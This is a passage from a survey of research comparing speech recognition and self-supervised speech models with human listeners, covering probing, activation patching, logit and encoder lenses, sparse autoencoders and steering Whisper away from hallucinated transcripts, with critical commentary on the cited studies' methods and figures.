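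This is probably because the activations differ much more between phones than between tones, so the clusters follow the phones. Using more clusters helps slowly, with the Mandarin tone score rising from 0.80 at 1,000 clusters to 0.87 at 5,000. Osakuade and King raised the scores without adding clusters, by clustering twice. They grouped the vowels into 50 clusters, subtracted the centre of each vowel's cluster from its activations, and sorted what was left into another 450. With the same total of 500 clusters, the tone scores rose to 0.79 for Mandarin and 0.83 for Yorùbá. They measured this only with probes, so it isn't known whether a system built on these clusters would make fewer mistakes with tone.

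## Experiments with specially constructed speech

The correlations in natural speech that can mislead a probe are also a problem for psycholinguists, who study how people process language. They usually construct recordings that differ in only one property, so that any difference in listeners' responses points to that property. Researchers can run the same recordings through a speech model and see whether its output changes as the listeners' responses did.

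A listener might respond by pressing a button or repeating a word. For a model, researchers examine its transcript, the probability it assigns to a letter or a whole recording, or its activations. None of these corresponds exactly to a button press, which complicates most comparisons between models and people.

### A sound between *l* and *r*

English words can begin with *tr* and *sl* but not with *tl* or *sr*. Linguists call such restrictions phonotactic constraints. In a classic experiment, Massaro and Cohen played people sounds ranging from *l* to *r*. When a sound was ambiguous, listeners tended to hear it as *r* after *t* and as *l* after *s*.

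De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) repeated this experiment with wav2vec 2.0 in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*. They synthesised the syllables "lih" and "rih" in two voices and put *t*, *s*, *v* or nothing in front. A program then morphed each *l* version into its *r* version in 11 steps, numbered 0 to 10. The original experiment used syllables like "tree", but they chose a different vowel so that no real word could influence the result.

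They first tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned for speech recognition, which gives every letter a probability at each frame. Across the frames of the morphed sound, they compared the highest probability of L with the highest probability of R. R became more probable than L at step 4 after *t* and at step 6 after *s*. At step 5, the same mixture of the two sounds therefore produced a higher probability for R after *t* and for L after *s*.

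A model without transcription training has no letter probabilities, so the researchers also used a measure based on activations:

$$\mathrm{sim}(X, R) = 1 - \frac{D(X,R)}{D(X,R) + D(X,L)}$$

Here $X$ is the average activation vector for the morphed sound, $L$ and $R$ are the averages for the clear sounds at the two ends of the scale, and $D$ is the cosine distance. If $X$ is 0.2 from $R$ and 0.3 from $L$, the score is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the sound is closer to *r*. The effect of context is the difference between the scores after *t* and after *s*.

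This effect appeared around the fourth Transformer layer of the recogniser, and a weaker version appeared at about the same depth in the purely self-supervised model. Neither a network with random weights nor one trained on non-speech sounds showed a comparable effect. Learning from recorded English therefore seems to be enough to produce the bias.

The evidence covers only one pair of sounds, and de Heer Kloots and Zuidema call their experiments exploratory. They also restricted the choice to L and R, as the human experiment did, although at some steps the recogniser gave another letter the highest probability.

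In a bachelor's thesis, Dawid (2026) looked for a related bias called the Ganong effect, in which people hear an ambiguous sound as whichever phoneme completes a real word. Dawid compared the activations of two recognisers and suggested that architecture and training objective influence how they sort ambiguous sounds. Dawid also warned against applying experiments designed for human listeners directly to recognisers.

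### "Thim packet" and "thim leaflet"

In fluent speech, "clean pan" often comes out as "cleam pan" because the speaker's lips are already closing for the *p*. This change is called place assimilation. Listeners usually understand "clean" without noticing the change, and there are two main explanations for this. They may have learned that *n* can turn into *m* before sounds like *p* and *b*, and undo the change. Or they may recognise that "cleam" isn't a word and choose the most similar word instead.

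The phrase "cleam spoon" helps distinguish the two explanations. An *s* doesn't turn a preceding *n* into *m*, so a listener who relies on the sound pattern should compensate less often here than in "cleam pan", while one who relies on vocabulary should compensate equally often in both.

Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, used recordings from a 2009 experiment with 26 American listeners. The 144 recordings covered 16 target words, each in three contexts and three carrier sentences. The speaker deliberately pronounced a full *m* in "cleam" (for "clean"), so the recogniser couldn't rely on traces of *n*.

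The word "thin" shows how the test works:

1. The speaker says "thim packet", where the *p* could have caused the change, "thim leaflet", where the *l* could not, and "thin notebook", with no change.
2. The recogniser, a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 without a separate language model, transcribes all three. In the first carrier sentence it wrote "thin packet", "thim leaflet" and "thin notebook", as the sound-pattern explanation predicts.
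3. The researchers repeat the test in the other carrier sentences. In the second, the recogniser wrote "thin packet" and "thin leaf let". In the third, it wrote "thim packet" and "then leaflet", which is closer to the opposite of the prediction.
4. They calculate the compensation rate, the share of transcripts with the original consonant, over all the words.

Results for a single word vary so much that only the totals are informative. In the transcripts that Pouw and colleagues published, the recogniser restored the original consonant in about 75% of the recordings where assimilation was possible and 40% of those where it was not. The gap shows that the next sound matters, but a recogniser that used only the next sound should rarely have restored the consonant in the second group, so this one probably relied on vocabulary as well.

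The frequency of word pairs in the fine-tuning data explains part of the pattern. The recogniser tended to give the original consonant a higher probability when the pair was more common (a rank correlation of 0.40). But it correctly wrote "mad brother" for "mab brother" even though "mad brother" never occurred in that data, and it twice wrote "greak match" although "great match" occurred dozens of times.

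In another set of sentences, the changes produced real words. "A quick rum picks you up" could contain either "rum" or an assimilated "run", whereas "a quick rum does you good" can only contain "rum". Because "rum" is a real word, it can't be ruled out by vocabulary in either sentence. The recogniser compensated much less often with these sentences, though still somewhat more when the next sound allowed assimilation.

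People and wav2vec 2.0 differed when an earlier sentence made "run" more likely. In a 2001 experiment, 83 British listeners heard sentences like these and then decided whether a word on a screen was real. After "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity", hearing "rum" sped up their response to the original word, such as "run", by about 20 milliseconds, but only if the next sound allowed assimilation. The same introduction didn't increase wav2vec 2.0's compensation rate. The model gave the original consonant an average probability of 0.14 with the introduction and 0.17 without it. In a brief test, Whisper compensated more often overall, but the earlier sentence didn't affect it either, even though its decoder is a kind of language model.

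In the first set of recordings, the recogniser also compensated more often overall than the listeners did. This difference is harder to interpret because their tasks differed. The listeners first heard "clean" on its own and had to decide whether it occurred in the sentence, which may have drawn their attention to the *m*, while the recogniser only had to write the sentence down.

### From matching behaviour to a mechanism

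A model could match human responses perfectly and still work differently from people. A recogniser might apply something like a general rule about *n* before *p*, or it might have learned many separate sound sequences, and the transcripts would be the same. Pouw and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show how the model compensates, so they also examined its activations.

They trained probes on other recordings to distinguish pairs of consonants such as *n* and *m*, then applied them to the altered consonants. When the recogniser transcribed the consonant as *n*, the probe usually classified it as *m* in the early and middle layers and as *n* in the last ones. When the recogniser transcribed it as *m*, the probe classified it as *m* in every layer. The network therefore seems to compensate in its last layers, after earlier ones have represented the sound as pronounced.

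To find the cause, the researchers ran the model on "thim packet" and saved the output of each attention head and multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between frames, and MLPs process each frame separately. The researchers then ran the model on "thim leaflet" and replaced one component's output at selected frames with the saved version to see whether *m* became *n*.

Replacing the output of an early MLP (layers 1 to 5) at the start of "leaflet" changed the transcript to "thin". The replacement had to cover about seven frames around the *l*. Replacing a single frame did not have this effect, and replacing the whole word worked no better. In layers 6 to 12, only replacements within "thim" worked, presumably because information about the next sound had already reached that word. Two attention heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5, appeared to carry it there. Other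 word pairs showed the same MLP pattern, but the important heads varied.

This is good evidence that a single neighbouring sound can cause the recogniser to compensate. It doesn't explain the 40% of cases in which the recogniser compensated without a suitable neighbour. Both recordings contained the non-word "thim" and differed in the next word, so exchanging activations between them could only reveal the effect of that next word. Testing the role of vocabulary would require a pair in which the altered form is a word in one recording and a non-word in the other.

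### Missing and distorted sounds

When a cough covers one sound in a word, people often hear the word as complete, an illusion called phonemic restoration. In experiments from the 1970s, listeners restored a sound when noise replaced it but noticed the gap when silence did.

Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, tested large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on 30 words and 30 invented words with matching endings, such as "taxonomy" and "nastonomy". They manipulated an *m*, *n*, *r* or *l* at the start of the last syllable. There were five versions of each recording:

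- the original
- noise added on top of the sound
- noise in place of the sound
- silence in place of the sound and its traces in the neighbouring sounds
- silence in place of the sound alone

Three probes then predict where in the mouth the missing consonant should have been produced, in what manner (as a nasal, for instance), and whether the vocal cords should have vibrated.

Adding noise did the least damage overall, and replacing the consonant with noise did the most. The odds that a probe correctly identified where in the mouth the consonant was made were about 2.4 times higher with the longer silence than with replacement noise in wav2vec 2.0, and 4.4 times higher in Whisper. This reverses the human pattern. When noise replaced the consonant, 74% of the wrong answers for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% for Whisper were fricatives, hissing sounds like *s* and *f*. The models seem to have represented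 the noise as speech, whereas people hear it as covering the speech.

The reversal should be interpreted with some caution. Gessinger and colleagues took the human results from earlier experiments, which measured whether a word sounded intact, whereas a probe measures which consonant the activations resemble. They also probed only Whisper's encoder, and the decoder might still have produced the correct word.

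Real words helped wav2vec 2.0, as they help people, but made no difference in Whisper's encoder. The researchers suggest that Whisper's use of word fragments may reduce the contrast between real and invented words, since invented words can also consist of familiar fragments. Another possibility is that Whisper uses knowledge of whole words mainly in its decoder, which they did not test.

Earlier experiments with distorted speech had produced mixed results. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel summed up their 2023 comparison in its title, *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*. Gessinger and colleagues describe another test from that year, in which a different team added noise designed to mislead Whisper. Whisper's accuracy fell substantially, even though the noise was 35 to 45 decibels quieter than the speech and people could barely hear it.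 These tests used older systems and don't establish how well the best recognisers of late 2026 would do.

*Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) compares Whisper with people on sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing problems. It uses the speech reception threshold, the ratio of speech to noise at which a listener recognises half the words. This threshold allows a direct comparison between a person and a recogniser even when both make almost no errors on clean speech.

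Some models make errors that more closely resemble human ones. Elbanna's *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reproduces Signatures of Human Speech Perception* describes PARROT, which recognises phonemes from a simulation of the signals that leave the inner ear. According to *A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reveals the Role of Context*, PARROT was trained on 7.5 million utterances, and people and models did the same task, transcribing non-words. PARROT's phoneme confusions were similar to people's. Versions with access to the sounds both before and after a phoneme matched people better than versions with access to only the sounds before or only the sounds after.

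Elbanna takes this as evidence that people also use later sounds to identify earlier ones. The inference is plausible, and the "thim packet" results support it. But similar confusions are weak evidence of similar processing, because *m* and *n* sound alike and almost any recogniser will sometimes mix them up. The comparison between versions of the model is more informative, provided the best version doesn't match people simply because it is more accurate.

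### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Linguists often study grammar with minimal pairs, such as "the hospital appreciates Claire" and "the hospitals appreciates Claire". *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 116,300 written pairs into speech with one synthetic voice. Of these, 67,000 tested 67 points of grammar. The other 49,300 tested knowledge of concepts, for example "a kettle is used for boiling" and "a hammer is used for boiling".

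For each of 16 models, a linear probe trained on activations averaged over each sentence classified the sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. In self-supervised models, the best layers gave accuracies above 90% for syntax, 80% to 90% for word forms such as verb endings, and around 60% for concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. Although trained without text, these models did better than the encoders of speech recognisers.

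The high scores for grammar may overstate what the models represent. In one pair, the acceptable sentence is "Even Suzanne has really joked around" and the unacceptable one has "ever" instead of "really". If the other pairs in that task follow the same template, a probe can succeed by detecting "ever", without any information about where the word is allowed. This shortcut doesn't work for concept pairs like the one about the kettle and the hammer, because their words change from pair to pair. The test design could therefore explain some of the gap between the grammar and concept scores. A baseline that only counts words, like the one Choi and colleagues used for spoken commands, would show how much.

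Researchers can test a speech language model without a probe because the model assigns a probability to any recording. Each item in the sBLIMP benchmark pairs a grammatical recording with an ungrammatical one, and the model scores a point if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. A companion benchmark, sWUGGY, does the same with words and non-words.

Some written pairs don't work as speech. The French verb forms *aurais* and *aurait*, for example, sound the same, so a listener can't tell them apart. *GSLM2* (2026) describes French and German versions of sBLIMP that exclude such pairs. A text model, Llama 3.1 405B, picked out the contrasts that can't be heard, and removing them left 1,464 French and 2,249 German pairs. Checking a sample with human listeners would be a stronger safeguard.

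### How predictable is a spoken word?

In *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (October 2026), Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues raised a deeper objection to these benchmarks. A speech language model assigns a probability to a particular recording, and this probability depends on the voice, intonation and microphone as well as the words. A low probability could mean that the sentence is ungrammatical or that the speaker has an unusual voice.

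The researchers encountered this problem while studying surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. Surprisal theory holds that less predictable words take more effort to process. Researchers have usually tested the theory on listeners by applying a text model to a transcript, which leaves out how the words were spoken.

Suppose that after "The doctor prescribes the", there were only two ways to pronounce "drug", and a speech model gave them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03. The surprisal of a recording with the first pronunciation would be $-\log_2 0.01$, or 6.6 bits. The word itself has a probability of 0.04 and a surprisal of only 4.6 bits. Real words have far too many possible pronunciations to add up, so Hopton and colleagues estimated the total from a sample:

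$$\hat{p}(w_1 \dots w_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n \, \frac{p(s_n)}{q(s_n)}$$

They generated $N = 500$ spoken versions of each sentence with a speech synthesiser. In the formula, $s_n$ is version $n$ up to the word $w_t$, $p$ is the probability the speech language model assigns to it, and $q$ is the probability the synthesiser assigns to it. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the synthesiser producing some versions more often than others. The factor $a_n$ is 1 if a small version of Whisper confirms that the recording contains the right words, and 0 if not. Dividing the estimate for $w_1 \dots w_t$ by the one for $w_1 \dots w_{t-1}$ gives the probability of $w_t$ given the words before it.

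The estimates were tested on existing measurements of pupil size, which increases with mental effort, from 21 people listening to 162 sentences. Some sentences had predictable endings, and others had less predictable ones, such as "Bill might discuss the foam". For all four speech language models, the surprisal of the word predicted pupil size better than the surprisal of the particular recording.

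However, once the researchers added time within the sentence to the statistical model, no form of surprisal improved the predictions, including surprisal from a text model. The earlier improvements might reflect how pupils change over the course of a sentence. Also, a single speaker had read all the sentences in a flat tone, so the voice could have little effect. The objection to sBLIMP and sWUGGY doesn't depend on the pupil data, because it follows from what these models assign probabilities to. A researcher could test how serious it is by recording the same pairs in several voices and counting how often the higher-scoring item changes.

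### Phrasing in synthetic speech

Constructed sentences can also test text-to-speech models. In "When the doctor left the patient slept", a reader may at first take "the patient" to be the person whom the doctor left. A speaker can keep listeners from making this mistake by putting a break, known as an intonational phrase boundary, after "left". A model needs some information about the sentence's structure to put the break in the right place.

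*A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (Pouw, Alishahi and Zuidema, 2025) found that synthesisers needed a comma to place the boundary correctly in ambiguous sentences of this kind, although in simpler sentences they did use grammatical cues other than punctuation. After fine-tuning on sentences without commas at these boundaries, models produced intonation that reflected the grammatical structure more clearly. This suggests that the difficulty comes at least partly from training data that lets models rely on commas.

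### Should linguists study speech models?

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald's article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, explains how language models and linguistic theory can inform each other, concentrating on models that generate text. In a commentary on the article, *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2025) agree that neural networks can provide insight into human language, but argue that researchers should look beyond text for much of that insight.

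Their main objection is that text comes already divided into units, so part of the listener's problem is already solved. Text also leaves out most of the intonation, and its ambiguities differ from those of speech. "Sun" and "son" sound the same but are spelled differently, while a speaker's intonation can show whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" calls for a choice or a yes or no. They think attaching a speech recogniser or audio tokens to a text model would not remove this limitation.

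De Heer Kloots and colleagues also see a theoretical result in the experiments so far, which is that self-supervised models learn relevant patterns from sound alone, whereas earlier neural models of speech perception had categories such as phonemes built in. The *l* and *r* experiment is an example. Other studies they cite found that models trained on music or environmental sounds resembled people in some respects more than models trained only on speech did, for example in detecting abstract patterns in sequences of tones. Some of what people need to learn language may therefore come from general hearing.

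A defender of text models could reply that many central questions in linguistics concern syntax and meaning, where the evidence for speech models is weakest. In the assimilation experiments, wav2vec 2.0 did not use an earlier sentence that influenced people. Probes also did little better than chance on the concepts that He and colleagues tested. For these questions, the details of the speech signal may distract more than they help.

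The wav2vec 2.0 models in the experiments on *l* and *r* and on assimilation also depend partly on text. They learned from audiobooks, which are written language read aloud, and the assimilation results come mainly from a version also trained on transcripts. De Heer Kloots and colleagues hope that speech models will eventually help with the many local and regional varieties that people rarely or never write down. A model for such a variety would have to learn from conversation, and few experiments with specially constructed speech have used models trained that way.

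## Changing a model's internal activity to find what its output depends on

Pouw and colleagues exchanged activations between "thim packet" and "thim leaflet", two recordings that differed in only one word. Most experiments of this kind use recordings that are less closely matched. Their conclusions depend on what the researchers substitute for the original activations and on what else the change disturbs.

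### How recognisers choose between *livre* and *livres*

French *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") normally sound the same. In *elle a perdu les livres* ("she lost the books"), the article *les* is the only audible sign of the plural, so a recogniser needs it to spell the noun correctly. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, used 1,000 recordings like this to find where information about the article reaches the noun. All five recognisers they tested had transcribed both words correctly in every recording.

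Their main method, value zeroing, alters the attention layers, in which frames exchange information. Each frame has a value vector, and every frame's output includes a weighted sum of the value vectors of all frames. The weights alone can mislead, because a large weight on a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. Value zeroing measures the contribution itself:

1. Run the recording through the model and save one layer's output.
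2. Set the value vectors for the frames of *les* to zero in that layer, and leave everything else alone.
3. Compute the output again and measure how much the vectors for *livres* have moved.

As a formula, the contribution of word $j$ to word $i$ is

$$S_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{n \in I} \left(1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_n,\, \tilde{x}_n^{\neg j})\right)$$

where $I$ is the set of frames for word $i$, $\tilde{x}_n$ is the original output for frame $n$, and $\tilde{x}_n^{\neg j}$ is the output after zeroing word $j$. The researchers then scaled the scores so that all the words in a sentence add up to 1. If zeroing *les* moves the vectors for *livres* by 0.06 and the movements for all words total 0.20, *les* contributes 0.3.

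In XLSR-53, a multilingual recogniser from the wav2vec 2.0 family, the article contributed most in layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. In the encoder of Whisper medium, its contribution was hardly larger than in a network with random weights. Whisper's decoder relied instead on the written *les* it had already produced.

Mohebbi and colleagues checked this by changing the input. Silencing *les* in the audio sharply reduced the confidence of the wav2vec 2.0 models in the correct noun. It made little difference to Whisper as long as the decoder still received the written *les*. Replacing the written article with an unknown token did reduce Whisper's confidence, even with the audio intact. (An unknown token might lower confidence in any word that follows, so blanking an unrelated word would have been a useful control.)

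Whisper still needs the spoken article to write *les*. But the noun then depends on the written article, so a mistake in the article would probably lead to a mistake in the noun.

A probe alone would have been misleading here. It distinguished singular from plural almost perfectly in Whisper's decoder, but it did nearly as well with random weights, presumably by recognising individual words.

The nouns may also not be perfect homophones. *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) found systematic differences in pronunciation within 35 pairs of English homophones, such as "wait" and "weight". If French has similar differences, a noun's pronunciation could provide some information about its number. The drop in confidence after silencing *les* suggests that the wav2vec 2.0 models couldn't rely on that information.

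### When the decoder settles on a word

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied a wider range of methods to Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM that connects Whisper large-v3's encoder to a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

One of these methods, the logit lens, shows which word the decoder would write if it stopped early. After the last decoder layer, the model multiplies its current vector by a matrix $E$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector $r^{l}$ from an earlier layer $l$:

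$$z^{l} = E\, r^{l}$$

Suppose "the" scores highest after layer 15, "fifty" after layer 22, and "fifteen" from layer 25 to the end. Layer 25 is then the saturation layer, where the decoder's top prediction stops changing.

On 600 recordings in six languages, the probability of the final token stayed low until about layer 20 in both Qwen2-Audio and Whisper, then rose steeply. The token after the current one was also among the ten most likely candidates from about layer 21 in Qwen2-Audio, but only from about layer 29 in Whisper.

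The logit lens doesn't alter the model, so it can show when a word becomes likely but not why. Its readings of early layers are also doubtful, because training prepares only the last layer's output for multiplication by $E$. After Whisper's first layer, the lens gives the top token a probability of about 1, and this apparent certainty disappears in the following layers.

Glazer and colleagues also introduced an "encoder lens", which passes an intermediate encoder layer's output straight to the decoder, skipping the remaining encoder layers. When decoding from layers up to 22, Whisper mostly produced nothing or isolated punctuation. From layer 26, it transcribed a passage beginning "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Layers 27 to 30 often produced endless repetitions, and only the last two layers gave reliable transcripts. For 390 of 400 recordings in English, Spanish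 and Chinese, Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one layer, probably because it had memorised the sentence from a training set of emotional speech.

These outputs are better evidence of how the decoders respond to unfamiliar input than of how the encoder works. Layer 26 may well contain the rest of the "repose" passage in a form that the decoder can't use.

### "White lice" and "white rice"

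Pouw and colleagues' exchange of activations was an example of activation patching, which can also test whether a particular part of the network causes an error. As a formula, the patched activation is

$$\tilde{a}_C = (1-\alpha)\, a_C^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\, a_C^{\text{ref}}$$

$C$ is the part being tested, such as the attention block in layer 12. Its activation is $a_C^{\text{orig}}$ on the original recording and $a_C^{\text{ref}}$ on the reference recording. Setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces the original activation completely, and $\alpha = 0.5$ averages the two. Ablation is simpler and sets $\tilde{a}_C$ to zero.

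Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 spoken sentences with an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". They then replaced activations in parts of each model with activations from white noise to see whether this would restore the spoken word.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the expected word instead of the spoken one | 153 (22%) | 251 (36%) |
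| Errors repaired by patching either side | 136 (89%) | 176 (70%) |
| Errors repaired by patching the encoder | 130 (85%) | 171 (68%) |
| Errors repaired by patching the decoder | 126 (82%) | 147 (59%) |

They conclude that the encoder doesn't just process sound but also contains expectations about meaning, which can override what the speaker said.

I think a repair by noise is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest.

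An error apparently counts as repaired if patching any one of many components restores the spoken word. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, so there are 64 components without counting individual attention heads. If each patch had a 3% chance of turning "rice" into "lice", and the chances were independent, at least one patch would succeed in 1 − 0.97⁶⁴ = 86% of cases. Real patches are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why each component's success rate matters. The paper doesn't give those rates for this test.

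Noise could also produce the right answer by accident. "Rice" and "lice" are probably the two leading candidates, so noise that makes "rice" less likely will tend to promote "lice". A control could apply the same patches to sentences the model had transcribed correctly and count how many became wrong. The version Glazer and colleagues published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026 has the same figures and no such control.

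The test also can't locate the source of the error, because patching the encoder alone or the decoder alone could repair 120 of Whisper's 153 errors (130 + 126 − 136 = 120). The repairs do suggest that information about the spoken word often survived in the network even though Whisper output the wrong word. Patching in activations from the same voice saying "lice" in a neutral sentence would better test where context overrides the spoken word.

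Glazer and colleagues offer separate evidence that the encoder represents meaning. They synthesised 50 words in each of 11 categories, such as fruits, professions and countries, and trained linear probes to tell pairs of categories apart. Average accuracy reached 85.6% in the last encoder layer.

These probes could be using word form. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land" and many professions in "-er" or "-ist", and those two categories had the highest average accuracy of the five in the appendix (91.2% and 84.2%). But academic subjects averaged only 73.0%, despite endings such as "-ology". A classifier trained on spelling or phonemes alone would show how much of the accuracy word form can explain.

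The details of this experiment are also inconsistent. The number of category pairs is 66 in the main text and 47 in the appendix, but 11 categories form 55 pairs. The appendix also lists the activations as having 768 dimensions, which is the size of Whisper small, whereas large-v3 has 1,280.

### Repetition loops

Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, Whisper may write it hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings prone to such loops. They then tested three components in each decoder layer by ablating them and by patching in activity from clean recordings without repetition. The components were self-attention, which brings in information from the transcript so far; cross-attention, which brings in information from the audio encoder; and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

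Only changes to cross-attention had a measurable effect. Patching it in layer 23 resolved 76% of cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. Targeting only head 13 in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%.

This is better evidence than the "lice" experiment, because the same two layers account for most of the repairs, and changing the other components didn't work, so it's unlikely that just any disturbance breaks a loop. The result is also plausible, because a decoder that loses its place in the audio could easily continue with the text it has just written. In an example in the appendix, the cross-attention signal in layer 18 starts strong and fades during the loop, while the self-attention signal stays high. But the loop could be causing the fading, rather than the other way around.

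Layer 18 adds only 13%, yet one of its heads achieves 78.1%. These figures could both be right if the 13% covers only cases that layer 23 had left unresolved, which would mean that the two layers mostly repair the same recordings. The 78.1% can't be a share of 102 recordings, since 79 would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%. It may refer to a subset, or to the amount of repeated text.

The paper describes the head as one of 640 in the model, but 640 is the number of cross-attention heads in the decoder alone. The paper also gives no word error rate for ordinary speech after the change, which matters more to anyone who wants to use the change as a repair.

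### Telling good transcripts from bad ones

Glazer and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe could detect a bad transcript from the decoder's activations at the final token. They compared transcripts without errors to those with the highest word error rates. For Whisper, the best accuracy was 93.4% on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice, a collection of short recorded sentences. For Qwen2-Audio, the corresponding figures were 70.2% and 83.6%.

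The paper calls this hallucination prediction, but a transcript can have a high word error rate without containing hallucination, which is fluent text with no basis in the audio. The easier LibriSpeech test set has 2,620 recordings, and Whisper large-v3 gets only about 2% of the words wrong. The 200 worst transcripts, which the paper calls the bad group, therefore probably include many misspelt names and misheard words. The probe may detect poor transcripts in general. That would still be useful if it worked better than checking the probabilities Whisper assigned to its own words, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

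The sample was also small. The paper describes 150 good and 200 bad transcripts as a set of 400, but the accuracies in the appendix are consistent with a split of 210 training and 90 test transcripts. If so, the best result is 84 correct out of 90, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 97%. Layers 20 to 31 all scored between 88% and 93%, so layer 22 may not be special.

Another probe distinguished speech from non-speech with 100% accuracy in decoder layers 10 to 28, even though the test focused on noises that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. This suggests that Whisper's decoder contains the information needed to reject these sounds but doesn't use it. However, activations at the final token also reflect the text the decoder has just produced, so the probe may instead be detecting differences between text invented for a barking dog and a sentence from an audiobook.

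### Sparse autoencoders

Patching whole layers or heads changes many things at once, because a single activation usually responds to several unrelated properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more properties than they have dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions:

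1. It multiplies an activation vector $x$, which has 768 numbers in Whisper small, by a learned matrix to get a much longer list, for example 6,144 features.
2. It keeps only the strongest features, about 50 per frame, and sets the others to zero.
3. It reconstructs the original 768 numbers from the features that remain.
4. Training adjusts the matrices to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

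In symbols,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the step that discards the weaker features and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Nothing in this procedure gives a feature a meaning. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, often by listening to the sounds that activate it most.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper small with about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. They found features for laughter and whispering, and HuBERT features that mark where speech begins and ends. Automatic labelling worked less well for speech. For example, it described a feature that responds to the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking".

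If features correspond to real parts of a model's processing, training a second SAE from a different random start should find them again. Aparin and colleagues tested this on HuBERT. They counted a feature as reproduced if it and a feature in the other SAE were both active on more than half of the frames where either was active. On LibriSpeech, they reproduced 419 of the 6,144 features at layer 1 (7%), 2,930 at layer 7 (48%), 4,295 at layer 10 (70%) and 3,164 at layer 12 (51%). The paper's summary reports that over 50% of features are consistent, which fits layers 10 and 12 but not layers 1 and 7. On environmental sounds, the share at layer 12 was 30%. The paper doesn't report the same test for Whisper, the model used in its steering experiment.

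Detecting a sound also takes far fewer features than removing it. One or two features were enough to recognise a spoken vowel in HuBERT, but the researchers had to delete 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, to make the letter "A" almost unrecognisable to a newly trained classifier. The classifier could still recognise the other vowels until the researchers had deleted over 27% of the features, so the features do separate the vowels to some extent. But the model clearly represents "A" in more features than the one or two needed to detect it.

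### Steering Whisper away from invented text

Whisper's tendency to write fluent text for noise or silence, which can put invented statements into a medical record, is the main practical use of SAEs for speech so far. The method is called steering. A classifier first identifies the features that best predict whether Whisper will mistake a noise for speech. While Whisper runs, the researchers lower the features that predict a mistake, raise those that predict the opposite, and pass the reconstructed activations on to the rest of the network:

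$$x_{\text{steered}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,(f(x) + \alpha s) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $s$ contains −1 for features to lower, +1 for features to raise and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

With 100 features and $\alpha = 1$, Aparin and colleagues reduced the share of non-speech clips that Whisper small treated as speech from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. At $\alpha = 3$, the false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4%.

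The reduction is based on Whisper's internal estimate of whether a clip contains speech, so it doesn't directly measure how much invented text remained. Steering also may not have caused all of it. According to the appendix, passing the activations through the SAE without steering lowered the rate from 51% to 36% for one of the three collections of noise.

In June 2026, Aparin, Popov and colleagues extended the method to Whisper large-v3 and Chinese speech in a follow-up study, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They counted a non-speech clip as a hallucination if it passed Whisper's built-in filter, which combines the estimate of whether there is speech with the average probability of the written tokens. They scaled each change to the feature's usual strength and altered only 25 features in Whisper small and 10 in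 large-v3.

| Model and steered encoder layers | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Small, layer 12 | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Large-v3, layer 32 | 29.0% | 2.4% | 42.9% |
| Large-v3, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.7% | 59.9% |

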